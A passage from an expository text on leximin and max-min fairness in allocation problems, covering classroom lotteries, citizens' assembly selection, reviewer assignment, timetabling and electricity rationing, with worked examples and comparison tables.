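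Each site has some spare rooms, and each charter school needs a certain number of rooms and lists the sites it would accept. Schools had always declined offers split between sites, so a school's satisfaction is 1 if it gets all its rooms at one acceptable site and 0 otherwise. Its expected satisfaction is therefore its probability of getting all its rooms at one such site.

In one of their examples, site a has one spare room and site b has two. Schools 1, 2 and 3 need one room each and school 4 needs two. School 1 accepts only site a, school 2 accepts either site, and schools 3 and 4 accept only site b. The following lottery is leximin-optimal:

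| Probability | Site a | Site b |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | School 1 | Schools 2 and 3 |
| ¼ | School 1 | School 4 |
| ¼ | School 2 | School 4 |

Schools 3 and 4 cannot share site b, so they each get a chance of ½. Schools 1 and 2 each get ¾. A lottery that gave all four schools ½ would have the same minimum chance but would leave rooms empty unnecessarily.

Kurokawa and colleagues prove that the leximin lottery has four properties in this setting. Three of them are easy to show:

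- It is proportional, which here means that each of n schools has a chance of at least 1/n. Offering all the rooms to one school drawn at random would already achieve this, and the leximin lottery maximises the lowest chance.
- It is envy-free, so no school would have a better chance with another school's rooms. If school X would do better with school Y's rooms, the planner could occasionally give them to X instead. X's chance would rise and Y's would fall slightly, while staying above X's old chance. The original lottery would then not have been leximin-optimal.
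- It is Pareto-optimal, as every leximin solution is.

The fourth property, group strategyproofness, means that no group of schools can lie about their needs in a way that makes every member better off. Suppose a school lies and raises its chance from 50% to 60%. The honest lottery already gave the schools at 50% or below the best chances they could have together, so one of them must lose, say by dropping from 40% to 35%. If we choose the lowest-placed loser, nobody at or below 35% in the new lottery was worse off in the honest one. Mixing a little of the honest lottery into the new one would therefore raise the loser without hurting anyone at or below its level. So the new lottery is not leximin-optimal even for the false reports, which contradicts how the planner chose it. The liar's false report doesn't change this, because the liar is at 60%, well above the loser.

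A school can still help an ally without reducing its own chance. In a nine-school example, a school that needs two rooms at a four-room site claims to need three. Its own chance stays at ¼, but the claim leaves only one room to share, so a one-room school shares the site instead of another two-room school. The one-room school is then assigned less often to another site, where the ally's chance rises from ½ to ⅝. (The published example lists site 2 as acceptable to the one-room school, but the figures work only if this is site 1.) The lottery might therefore be open to abuse if one organisation ran several of the schools.

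Shah lists four conditions under which these properties hold more generally. The most restrictive, according to Shah, is that nobody values what an agent receives more than that agent does. A satisfied school meets it because it already has the highest possible satisfaction, but agents who rate items on a scale usually don't meet it.

### How many rooms the lottery fills

The leximin lottery fills, on average, at least a quarter of the most rooms any allocation could fill. With one site, it fills at least half. Suppose some draw fills t of c rooms, fewer than half. Every school it leaves out needs more than c − t rooms, or it would fit. Each of these schools must be at least as likely to be placed as this draw is to happen, or the planner could shift some probability to it from schools with better chances. The draw therefore happens at most half the time. Any other draw that fills fewer than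 half the rooms would have to leave out the same schools, which is impossible without wasting room. The rest of the time the lottery fills more than c − t rooms, so the average is at least c/2.

Kurokawa and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee is also a half when there are several sites. No proportional lottery can guarantee more. If a site has 18 rooms, one school needs all 18 and nine others need 10 each, only one school fits at a time, so each must get a one-in-ten chance. The lottery fills 10.8 rooms on average, and with more schools the share of rooms filled falls towards a half.

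No comparable guarantee holds for the number of schools satisfied. Suppose ten schools need one room each at a ten-room site, and a hundred others each need all ten. The leximin lottery satisfies 1.1 schools on average, although the site could fit ten. Individual draws can also be poor even when the average is acceptable.

The lottery did much better on simulated data based on the district's records. On average, it satisfied at least 98% of the maximum number of schools and filled at least 98% of the maximum number of rooms. This suggests that the extreme differences in size that cause the worst cases are rare in practice.

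The district never adopted the method. In January 2015 it asked charter schools to list acceptable sites, planning to compare the lottery with allocations made by hand. It ended the collaboration in April, for reasons the researchers did not learn. They report that it was hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. The word "lottery" drew legal objections, even though many charter schools admit pupils by lottery.

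### Building a lottery from weighted totals

Computing the classroom lottery is NP-hard, again by reduction from the partition problem. If one site has T rooms and the schools' needs add up to 2T, every school can have a ½ chance of being placed only if the schools split into two groups that each fill the site exactly.

A direct linear program needs a variable for every set of schools that can be satisfied together, and Kurokawa and colleagues could not run theirs with more than 15 schools. Their second algorithm solves the dual program, which attaches a weight to each school. An integer program repeatedly finds the set with the largest total weight among those that can be satisfied together, and the final lottery uses only these sets. The algorithm took just over three minutes on average for 300 schools and less than two hours for about 1,130, the number of charter schools in California.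 The lotteries mixed fewer than eight allocations on average.

Hartman and colleagues made this idea a general method by reducing leximin to min-sum. The planner supplies a solver that accepts any non-negative weights c₁, …, cₙ and finds the assignment with the largest weighted total, Σ_i c_i u_i, where u_i is agent i's satisfaction. The solver only needs to search single assignments, because a lottery's expected total cannot exceed that of the best single assignment in it.

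The two-item example from the discussion of rounding shows how weights lead to a lottery. Agent 1 values item a at 4 and item b at 2, and agent 2 values both at 3. If agent 1 has weight 3 and agent 2 has weight 4, the weighted value of item a is 12 for either agent, while that of item b is 6 for agent 1 and 12 for agent 2. The solver reaches the largest weighted total, 24, by giving b to agent 2 and a to either agent.

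No lottery can have an expected weighted total above 24, so the two agents cannot both expect more than 24/7, or about 3.43. The planner can reach this level by always giving b to agent 2 and giving a to agent 1 with probability 6/7. Without a lottery, the highest possible minimum is 3.

After this first round, later rounds apply the method based on sums to the expected satisfactions. Hartman and colleagues prove that the weighted-total solver is enough for every round. With indivisible goods and additive values, the solver simply gives each item to the agent whose weighted value for it is highest. The planner can therefore compute a leximin lottery in polynomial time, even though finding the best max-min assignment is NP-hard.

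If the solver guarantees only a fraction α of the best weighted total, the resulting lottery is at least as good under leximin as any other lottery would be if all its expected satisfactions were multiplied by α. For agents whose valuations have diminishing returns, this gives a factor of about 63% with high probability, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. The method also handles events with limited places, where groups of friends will attend only if all of them get in.

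The solver has to work after the planner rescales each agent's values separately, so a solver that relies on each agent's values adding up to 1 may not be suitable. The method also assumes that satisfactions are never negative and that one possible outcome gives everyone zero. Chores that somebody must do therefore need different treatment.

### When misreporting pays

The classroom lottery is strategyproof partly because a school is either satisfied or not. When agents report costs on a scale, lying can pay under both min-max and min-sum. Suppose these are the true costs:

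| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 6 |

If agent 1 gets item B, agents 1 and 2 bear costs of 5 and 2. If agent 1 gets item A, they bear costs of 3 and 6. Min-max chooses the first assignment because its highest cost is 5 rather than 6. But if agent 1 claims that B costs 9, the first assignment's highest cost appears to be 9, so min-max chooses the second. The false report lowers agent 1's cost from 5 to 3 and raises agent 2's from 2 to 6.

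Min-sum also chooses the second assignment after the lie, because the apparent totals are 11 for the first and 9 for the second. It is slightly harder to exploit in this example, since a claim just above 6 changes the min-max result but only a claim above 7 changes the min-sum result.

Normalising the costs does not prevent this. Each agent's true costs add up to 8, and agent 1 can keep the same total by claiming 1 for A and 7 for B. The apparent costs are then (7, 2) if agent 1 gets B and (1, 6) if agent 1 gets A, so agent 1 gets A under both objectives.

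A lottery reduces the gain from lying but does not remove it. With honest reports, the leximin lottery is a fair coin flip, and each agent has an expected cost of 4. If agent 1 reports a cost of 9 for item B, the lottery gives agent 1 item A with probability 0.7. Agent 1's true expected cost falls to 3.6, and agent 2's rises to 4.8.

If costs are in money and the agents can pay, a charge can protect min-sum. The planner makes whoever gets item A pay the extra cost that this imposes on the other agent. Agent 1 would have to pay 4 for item A, because agent 2's cost rises from 2 to 6, but A saves agent 1 only 2. Agent 1 therefore has no reason to lie. (Economists call the general version of this rule the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.)

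Whether a rule is strategyproof also depends on which total it maximises. In another of Kurokawa and colleagues' examples, one school needs three rooms and a second needs two, at a site with four. A rule that fills as many rooms as possible gives the first school its three rooms, so the second can gain by claiming to need all four. A rule that satisfies as many schools as possible is strategyproof if it breaks ties at random or in a fixed order, because asking for more rooms only makes a school harder to fit in. But this rule can shut out large schools altogether. For example, if three schools need one room each at a two-room site and a fourth school needs both rooms, the fourth never gets them.

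To check how vulnerable an assignment is to misreporting, the planner can treat the reports as true, change one agent's report at a time and solve the problem again. In the example above, this would show that agent 1 can gain 2 by overstating the cost of item B by slightly more than 1. The test shows whose reports are worth verifying, but not whether anyone has lied. Using measured costs, such as machine hours or travel times, avoids much of the problem.

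### Selecting a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected members of the public who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2–5% volunteer, and these volunteers are not representative. Graduates, for example, tend to be overrepresented. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw a panel that meets all of them.

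The quotas usually make equal chances impossible. A volunteer from a group that rarely responds needs a higher chance than one from a group that often does. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits such panels, used to add people one at a time, choosing randomly among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Researchers call this method Legacy. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, replaced it with a leximin lottery over whole panels and compared the two methods on ten real pools of volunteers. These are six of them:

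| Panel size and pool | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, leximin | Leximin running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 70 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
| 44 of 161 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% | 6 seconds |
| 35 of 312 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% | 20 seconds |
| 170 of 342 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| 75 of 825 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% | 7 minutes |
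| 110 of 1,727 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |

Legacy almost never chose some volunteers, typically those with many characteristics overrepresented in the pool. Leximin also raised the chances of many other volunteers. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers were less likely to be chosen under Legacy than anyone was under leximin.

The algorithm resembles the one for classrooms. It starts with a few panels and computes the fairest lottery over them. It then gives more weight to volunteers with low chances of selection and uses an integer program to find the valid panel with the largest total weight. If this panel can improve the lottery, the algorithm adds it and repeats. Otherwise the lottery is optimal.

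Organisers can also let volunteers check their own chances. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, some of them repeated, and drew three digits live to choose one. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used the leximin algorithm for more than 40 panels. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) adds that organisers used the method to select Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition.

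### Why leximin is easy to manipulate here

Volunteers report their own characteristics, and a lie about them changes which panels appear to meet the quotas. The classroom proof does not cover such lies, because a charter school can misrepresent only what it wants.

An example adapted from *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024), with labels and numbers added, shows the effect. A panel of ten, drawn from 100 volunteers, must contain exactly five city residents and exactly five graduates. The pool consists of 25 city graduates, 25 rural non-graduates, 49 city non-graduates and one rural graduate. To meet both quotas, a panel must have equal numbers of city non-graduates and rural graduates, so it contains either one of each or neither.

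Leximin puts the rural graduate on every panel, because this is the only way to raise the low chances of the 49 city non-graduates. Minimising the largest chance, which Baharav and Flanigan call Minimax, has the opposite effect:

| Objective | Rural graduate | Each city non-graduate | Each of the other 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% | 17.2% |
| Minimax | 19.2% | 0.4% | 19.2% |

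Now suppose one city non-graduate claims to be a rural graduate. The pool then appears to contain two rural graduates, and leximin puts both on every panel to make room for more city non-graduates. The liar's chance of selection rises from 2% to 100% under leximin, but only from 0.4% to 18.5% under Minimax.

In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed that this weakness of leximin is general and that, even in very large pools, a volunteer can sometimes raise their chance of selection almost to certainty by lying. They also studied objectives based on the p-norm, which raise each chance to a power p before adding them up. With these, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/p) as the pool size n grows. As p increases, this rate approaches 1/n, the best possible, and the objective approaches Minimax. But Minimax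 often gives some volunteers little or no chance. In eight of the nine real pools that Baharav and Flanigan examined, its lowest chance was zero to two decimal places.

### The Goldilocks objective

Baharav and Flanigan proposed an objective that penalises both very high and very low chances. The planner minimises

largest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / smallest chance

where γ sets the importance of the second term and is usually 1. In the example the average chance is 0.1. If the rural graduate has a chance of q, each city non-graduate has q/49, so the objective is 10q + 4.9/q whenever q is the largest chance. This is smallest at q = 0.7, which gives the middle row of the table.

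The liar still gains under Goldilocks, where the same lie raises their chance of a seat from 1.4% to 49%. Another example has a pool ten times as large, but again ten seats and one genuine rural graduate, with the other groups in about the same proportions. There, the lie raises the chance to about 16% under Goldilocks but still to 100% under leximin.

Baharav and Flanigan prove a similar difference for groups of liars, assuming that every combination of characteristics in the pool belongs to many people. If c people in a pool of n lie, the largest possible gain is of order (√c)/n under Goldilocks, but can be of order c/n under leximin. So if 1% of the pool lies, the largest gain shrinks under Goldilocks as the pool grows, but need not shrink under leximin.

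They also compared the objectives on the nine real pools. In four of these, the quotas made somebody's selection certain under any method, so no objective could lower the largest chance. The other five are more informative. In this table, the lowest chance is a percentage of the best attainable lowest chance, and the largest chance is a multiple of the smallest attainable largest chance:

| Pool | Leximin: lowest, largest | Goldilocks: lowest, largest | Minimax: lowest, largest |
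|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 2.00 | 72%, 1.10 | 0%, 1.00 |
| 2 | 100%, 1.33 | 90%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.00 |
| 5 | 100%, 1.17 | 95%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.00 |
| 6 | 100%, 1.11 | 100%, 1.09 | 25%, 1.00 |
| 7 | 100%, 3.50 | 70%, 1.38 | 0%, 1.00 |

Goldilocks keeps the lowest chance of selection at most 30% below its best possible value, and often reduces the largest chance a great deal. Its advantage looks smaller in *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a larger comparison covering 47 real pools. The largest chance averaged 95.8% under a smoothed version of Goldilocks and 97.5% under leximin, while the lowest averaged 7.7% and 8.0% respectively. In at least half of these pools, somebody was certain of selection under either method. Changing the objective helps little in such cases, and organisers would do better to loosen a quota or recruit more volunteers from the scarce group.

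De Azevedo and Gölz also point out that two lotteries can give everyone the same chances but produce very different panels. The usual algorithm draws from relatively few panels, so some volunteers may almost always serve together. The researchers removed one quota at a time, such as the one on age, and checked whether panels in the resulting lotteries still met it. In many cases, none of the panels in the leximin lottery did. They propose drawing uniformly from all valid panels instead, which resists manipulation well but lowers the average minimum chance to 3.4%. A second version aims for the leximin chances while spreading the probability over as many panels as possible, but it finished within the time limit on only 48 of 86 pools.

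According to sortition organisers, people who lie usually do so alone and tend to claim hard-to-verify membership of a marginalised group. Baharav and Flanigan tested this kind of lie by letting one volunteer report the most underrepresented value of every characteristic. When they duplicated the pool, the liar's gain fell under Goldilocks but not under max-min. Organisers can run the same test on their own pool before the draw and ask for proof of the characteristics that would most raise a volunteer's chance of selection.

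## Comparing the objectives on real data

The five-agent chain shows that protecting one agent can leave the others much worse off, but its numbers are invented. Researchers have also compared several objectives on the same real data, including conference bids, university timetables and household electricity demand. In many of these comparisons, the fairer assignment had a total that was only slightly worse. In others the total was much worse, and the result sometimes depends on which total the researchers used.

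### Reviewers' bids

At the 2008 European Symposium on Algorithms, 202 papers needed four reviews each from 14 reviewers, so each reviewer had 57 or 58 papers. Reviewers marked their interest in papers as high, medium or low. In *Assigning Papers to Referees*, Garg, Kavitha and colleagues (2010) gave these levels 3, 2 and 1 points and compared four objectives: maximum total points, max-min, leximin and rank-maximal assignment.

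The rank-maximal rule ranks each reviewer's assigned papers from most to least wanted. It makes the reviewers' first papers collectively as good as possible, then their second papers, and so on. With only two levels of interest, the result is also leximin-optimal, and a program can find it in polynomial time. With three levels, even finding a max-min assignment is NP-hard. Garg and colleagues therefore let the solver divide papers between reviewers, used the raise-and-freeze method, and rounded the result. Rounding lowers each reviewer's total by less than 2 points, a small loss for someone with 58 papers.

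The assignment that maximised total points favoured reviewers who had bid on many papers. One reviewer marked 55 papers as high interest and received more than 50 of them. Another marked only 10 as high and 7 as medium, and received 8 of the high and 5 of the medium papers. This reviewer's load of 58 papers scored 79 points out of a possible 85. The leximin and rank-maximal assignments gave the second reviewer all 17 papers marked high or medium.

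Max-min reached such a low total that Garg and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Some reviewers had bid on very few papers, so their points were low in every assignment. Once these reviewers had as many points as they could get, satisfying other reviewers' bids did not improve the max-min objective. Leximin removed this problem, which is called the drowning effect.

Leximin's drawbacks were modest. It honoured as many high and medium bids combined as the largest-total assignment did, but fewer high bids. It honoured every high or medium bid from the four reviewers who had bid least, but the five who had bid most would have preferred the largest-total assignment.

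The size of the injustice depends on whether it is measured in raw points or in shortfall from the best possible score. The reviewer with 79 points was 6 short of the best possible. The one with more than 50 favourites missed at most four, for a shortfall of up to 8 points. The two were therefore in similar positions by shortfall, and the reviewer who bid little looks much worse off only on raw points.

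The 14 reviewers had 58 places each, or 812 in total, four more than the 808 reviews required. Garg and colleagues filled the four spare places with a dummy paper, which also needed an interest value. When they valued it as low interest, leximin gave the lighter loads to the four best-off reviewers. The lighter loads went to the four worst-off reviewers when the dummy paper was valued as high interest, which seems fairer.

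If reviewers largely agree about which papers are attractive, the total hardly differs between assignments. Suppose two reviewers each value papers 1 and 2 at 2 points and papers 3 and 4 at 1 point. Any assignment that gives each reviewer two papers has a total of 6, even if one reviewer gets both attractive papers.

### Weights within a bundle

*The Conference Paper Assignment Problem* used bids from a larger conference, with 146 reviewers and 175 papers. Each paper needed three or four reviews, and each reviewer took six or seven papers. The bids had four levels, worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 points.

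The study compared the largest total and plain max-min with a rule that applies ordered weights within each reviewer's bundle. A reviewer's best paper counts in full, the second-best half, the third-best a third, and so on, so another good paper is worth more to a reviewer who has few good ones. On average, reviewers received 4.2 papers from their top level under the largest total, 4.0 under the ordered weights and 3.0 under max-min.

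The ordered weights therefore assigned about 5% fewer top-level papers than maximising the total did, and max-min assigned 29% fewer. However, both rules distributed these papers more evenly. When the total was maximised, 35 reviewers received more than five top-level papers, while under the other two rules every reviewer received between one and five. Some of max-min's shortfall was probably due to the drowning effect, and running leximin on the same bids would have shown how much.

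A commercial integer-programming solver handled each of the three objectives in under a minute on four processor cores. The researchers first tried their own polynomial-time algorithm for the ordered weights, but it crashed their computers, which had 16 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm builds a very large network, with a separate point for every combination of reviewer, paper and weight. A good solver is therefore more useful than a polynomial-time guarantee to a planner with a few hundred reviewers.

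### Protecting the papers

Both of these studies aim to protect reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, argue that protecting papers matters more, because the purpose of reviewing is to accept the right papers, and because reviewers bid in a hurry, often without seeing the full text. Unusual and interdisciplinary papers are at particular risk, because few people are qualified to judge them and optimising the total may assign those people to other papers.

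The PeerReview4All algorithm starts from similarity scores, which estimate how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper. A paper's entry is the sum of its reviewers' scores. The algorithm makes the lowest entry as large as it can, fixes the reviewers of that paper, and repeats with the remaining papers. This resembles the greedy shortcut for leximin, so it may miss the exact leximin solution.

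An older rule required only that each paper have one well-qualified reviewer. Stelmakh and colleagues object that when a paper has four to six reviews, weak ones can outweigh a single good one. They also object that the rounding method of Garg and colleagues may give no useful guarantee on this kind of data. If similarities range from 0 to 1, rounding may lower a paper's total similarity by almost a full point, so a paper that could have had a total of 0.8 is guaranteed nothing. PeerReview4All guarantees a fraction of the best possible minimum, and that fraction depends on the number of reviewers per paper but not on the size of the conference.

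Stelmakh and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data, on similarities reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, and in a crowdsourcing experiment where they knew the right answers. They report that the results support their theory, in which a fairer assignment leads to more accurate acceptance decisions.

Maximising the total seems to harm papers at some conferences but not others. *Harm Ratio* (2024) compared several rules, including the largest total, Nash welfare and PeerReview4All, on data from ICLR 2018 and two years of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The largest total did well on the paper's proposed fairness measure for ICLR 2018 and CVPR 2018 but relatively badly for CVPR 2017, so an organiser can't assume that last year's comparison still holds.

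### What conferences use

In 2018, Stelmakh and colleagues listed the Toronto Paper Matching System, EasyChair and HotCRP, all widely used for conferences, among the systems that maximise some kind of total. According to *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), large conferences typically assign reviewers with software that combines bids, text similarity, subject areas and conflicts of interest, then optimises within limits on each reviewer's load and each paper's number of reviews. The paper mentions max-min as an objective that researchers have formalised, but does not name a conference that uses it.

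It also describes a two-phase system called Large Conference Matching, which moves reviewers towards papers near the acceptance threshold once the initial reviews are in. A paper with badly matched reviewers therefore benefits only if its initial scores happen to put it near the threshold.

One possible reason to prefer totals is that the largest total is easy to compute, while max-min is NP-hard. *The Conference Paper Assignment Problem* tentatively suggests this reason, but its own solver found a max-min assignment in under a minute. Computational difficulty may matter more at conferences with thousands of reviewers. *Group Fairness in Peer Review* (2024) describes two compromise algorithms that maximise the total while requiring a minimum score for every paper.

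Organisers may not be able to find out which objective their software uses. Garg and colleagues reported, citing a personal communication, that EasyChair maximised the total. *The Conference Paper Assignment Problem* reports that EasyChair, when asked, declined to explain its method and said the earlier description might be wrong or out of date. An organiser can still list the papers' scores from lowest to highest to see how the worst-matched ones fared.

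### University timetables

*Fairness in Academic Course Timetabling* (Mühlenthaler and Wanka, 2013) compares objectives on 21 problems from an international timetabling competition, labelled comp01 to comp21. The agents are curricula, sets of courses that must not clash. A timetable incurs penalties for rooms that are too small, isolated lectures, changes of room and courses squeezed into too few days. Each curriculum's entry in the dissatisfaction vector is the penalty from its own courses.

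For min-sum, they used the best known timetables for the competition's official total. For leximin, they used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a timetable, keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse timetable to avoid getting stuck. They ran it 50 times on each problem, for 192 seconds per run on one processor core.

Simulated annealing requires a measure of how much worse a new timetable is, whereas leximin only ranks timetables. Mühlenthaler and Wanka tried three such measures. Comparing the sorted vectors position by position worked best overall. Using only the first position where the vectors differ worked much worse, because it doesn't account for the size of the difference.

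Under the leximin ranking, the timetable from the leximin search was better than the min-sum timetable in 15 problems, equal in two and worse in four. An exact leximin solution can never rank below a min-sum one, so the search had not found the optimum in those four.

The worst entry fell in 12 of the 15 improved timetables, in one case from 45 to 10. In the other three it stayed the same, so both timetables were equally good under plain min-max, but leximin reduced the entries below it. In comp06, for example, the worst entry was 12 in both timetables, while the second-worst fell from 7 to 4.

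If we add up the entries of each published vector, the leximin timetable has a lower total than the min-sum timetable in 10 of the 15 improved problems. In comp03 the total falls from 171 to 115. This is possible because the min-sum timetables minimise the competition's official total, which counts each course's penalty once, while the vectors count it once for every curriculum that includes the course. Mühlenthaler and Wanka do not give official totals for the leximin timetables, so we do not know how much leximin increases the official total.

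A second paper shows how expensive leximin can be. Mühlenthaler and Wanka (2013), in *A Decomposition of the Max-min Fair Curriculum-based Course Timetabling Problem*, found a better leximin timetable for comp02, one of the four problems where the first search had failed:

| Timetable for comp02 | Curricula with penalty 4 | With 2 | With 1 | With 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best official total | 1 | 10 | 0 | 59 | 24 |
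| Leximin search | 0 | 32 | 5 | 33 | 69 |

The leximin timetable reduces the worst penalty from 4 to 2 but raises the number of curricula with any penalty from 11 to 37. A university would need a good reason to accept this, such as evidence that a penalty of 4 makes a timetable unworkable.

The second paper also tested whether using leximin within each step of the search improves the result. Once the courses in a time slot are fixed, assigning them to rooms is a one-to-one problem, which a program can solve exactly for either leximin or min-sum. When both versions ran for a million steps, the one with leximin room assignments found the better timetable in 18 of the 21 problems. Under the competition's time limit, however, min-sum room assignments led to better leximin results because the program could try many more timetables.

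Since the search is random, Mühlenthaler and Wanka also needed a way to average its results. They listed all possible sorted vectors in leximin order and averaged the positions of the results in that list. For two agents and whole-number costs, the list starts (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1). The average of (1, 1) and (2, 1) is therefore (2, 0), the vector halfway between them. Such averages help compare search methods, but they do not describe a typical timetable.

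To measure the trade-off directly, Mühlenthaler and Wanka started from the best official timetables of six problems and looked for more equal ones nearby. They measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when all shares are equal. In comp05, raising the official total from 291 to 302, or 3.8%, improved the index by 5.4%. In comp09 and comp21, they improved it by 3.5% and 1.4% without raising the total. Beyond an index of 0.94 to 0.97, further equality required much larger increases in the total. These results suggest starting from a good min-sum timetable and allowing a small increase in its total.

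Mühlenthaler and Wanka point out that the same approach would work for nurse rosters. The vector would have an entry for each nurse, made up of the penalties in that nurse's shifts.

### Rationed electricity

Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing*, used hourly demand data for 367 Nigerian households over 13 weeks. They set each day's supply at that day's average demand, so shortages occurred in the busier hours. A household gets either all the power it demands or none.

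The main method gives every household the same connection time and makes this time as long as possible. It forms q groups of households, with each group's combined demand within the supply and each household in exactly k groups. If each group is on for an equal part of the hour, every household has power for k/q of the hour.

Suppose three households demand 2, 1 and 1 kilowatts and the supply is 3 kilowatts. Dividing them into two separate groups that take equal turns gives each household 30 minutes of power per hour. Rotating equally through all three possible pairs gives each household 40 minutes, because each belongs to two of the three pairs.

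Finding the best groups is NP-hard, so Baghel and colleagues used fast rules that put each household into the first group with enough room. They compared the results with earlier methods by Oluwasuji and colleagues, including one designed to maximise comfort and another to maximise the electricity supplied. Comfort here is an estimate of how much a household values power at a given hour, based on its past demand.

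| Method | Hours for the worst-off household | Total hours | Total comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 1,951 | 716,145 | 296,630 |
| Maximise comfort | 1,920 | 717,031 | 303,217 |
| Maximise supply | 1,922 | 709,676 | 292,135 |

Equal time gave the worst-off household 31 more hours than maximising comfort did, and reduced the total hours by only 0.1%. The theoretical bound on the price of fairness allows a loss of almost 99% with this many households.

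But 0.1% probably understates the loss in total hours, because none of the methods was designed to maximise them. A rule that did so would disconnect the households with the largest demand first, since each of them uses power that could keep several households with lower demand connected. The 2.2% loss in total comfort is more informative, because the comparison method's objective was at least based on comfort.

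The worst-off household's comfort score was 0.81 under both of these methods and 0.83 under the method that maximises supply. Equalising connection time therefore gave the worst-off household more hours of connection but did not improve its comfort. A planner who cares about comfort should include comfort scores in the vector being optimised.

One of the older methods also shows why equality alone is a poor goal. It kept all households within one hour of each other but gave them about 1,764 hours each. Using the supply better while keeping the hours equal gave every household 187 hours more.

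### Equal time or equal energy

Baghel and colleagues also tried to equalise the amount of electricity that households receive. Suppose two households demand 3 and 5 kilowatts and the supply is 5 kilowatts, so they have to take turns. If each has power for half of an hour, they receive 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatt-hours. To receive equal amounts, the first needs power for five eighths of the hour and the second for three eighths. Each then gets 1.875 kilowatt-hours, and the total falls from 4 to 3.75.

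Plain max-min does badly on this scale because a household with very small demand receives little energy even if it is always connected. Suppose three households demand 5, 4 and 1 kilowatts and the supply is 6. The smallest household can receive at most 1 kilowatt-hour per hour, so amounts of (1, 3.2, 1) are optimal under max-min, although the first household could receive much more. Leximin gives about (2.2, 2.2, 1).

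The heuristics deal with this by keeping some of the smallest households connected all the time and sharing the remaining supply among the others. One heuristic shares energy as equally as possible, and another shares connection time equally. Each tries different numbers of permanently connected households and keeps the result that leximin ranks highest.

To measure fairness, Baghel and colleagues added up the smallest amount that any household without a permanent connection received in each hour of shortage. The sum was 2,413 when the households shared energy and 1,888 when they shared time, an improvement of 28%, but the total supply was 3.3% lower. The two sums do not always cover the same households, because the heuristics can connect different households permanently.

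*Fairly Wired*, the paper with the three households and two power lines, studies leximin for connection time itself. It is theoretical and does not measure the loss of supply on real data. It uses the same partition argument as for the classroom lottery to prove that even deciding whether every household can have power half the time is NP-hard.

For networks that branch out from the power station without forming loops, the paper gives an algorithm that approximates leximin as closely as the planner likes. It uses the method that builds a lottery from weighted totals, with shares of time instead of probabilities. In each round, the algorithm looks for the most valuable set of households that fits within the supply. This is a knapsack problem with the extra condition that the set must be connected to the station.

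*Embracing Fairness in Consumer Electricity Markets using an Automatic Market Maker* (2024) simulated a year of limited supply for 101 households under three rules. One maximised the volume of energy, another maximised revenue, and the third drew households at random under a fairness policy. The study found no particularly significant differences between the rules over the year. The fair rule was not max-min, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits the earlier point about rotation. If different households lose out on different days, their yearly totals may be close under any of the rules.

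### The measured price of fairness

The table collects the figures from these studies. In every row but the last, the arrow goes from the figure for an assignment chosen to optimise a total to the figure for the fairer assignment. In the last row, it starts from the figure for the heuristic that shares time equally. For the timetables, the totals are sums over curricula.

| Data and unit | Fairer objective | Worst entry | Total | Computing time |
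|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 symposium, points | Leximin | 79 → 85 for one low bidder | Fewer high-interest papers | Not given |
| 146 reviewers, top-level papers | Max-min | At least 1 under the fairer rule | Average 4.2 → 3.0 (−29%) | Under 1 minute |
| 146 reviewers, top-level papers | Ordered weights | At least 1 under the fairer rule | Average 4.2 → 4.0 (−5%) | Under 1 minute |
| Timetable comp02, penalty | Leximin | 4 → 2 | 24 → 69 | 1 million steps a run |
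| Timetable comp03, penalty | Leximin | 13 → 6 | 171 → 115 | 192 seconds a run |
| Timetable comp06, penalty | Leximin | 12 → 12 | 52 → 93 | 192 seconds a run |
| Timetable comp18, penalty | Leximin | 17 → 4 | 197 → 107 | 192 seconds a run |
| 367 households, hours | Max-min time | 1,920 → 1,951 | 717,031 → 716,145 (−0.1%) | Nearly linear in households |
| 367 households, energy | Leximin heuristic | 1,888 → 2,413 | 1,363,650 → 1,319,220 (−3.3%) | Not given |

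Two of the studies show that min-max alone can leave avoidable dissatisfaction. At the 2008 symposium, the max-min assignment left so much that the researchers discarded it. In 3 of the 21 timetabling problems, leximin produced a better timetable than a rival that would have been equal under min-max. This count probably understates the risk, because the rival timetables came from solvers that minimised a total, which also helps to keep down the values below the worst one.

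The objectives differed least when there was little dissatisfaction to distribute. In comp11, neither timetable had any penalties. In comp07, comp10 and comp20, the official totals were only 6, 4 and 4, and the leximin search produced a worse timetable than the min-sum one. Mühlenthaler and Wanka conclude that enforcing fairness is unnecessary in such cases. A planner whose min-sum solution has only a few small penalties can usually use it without also optimising for fairness.

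### A checklist for one's own data

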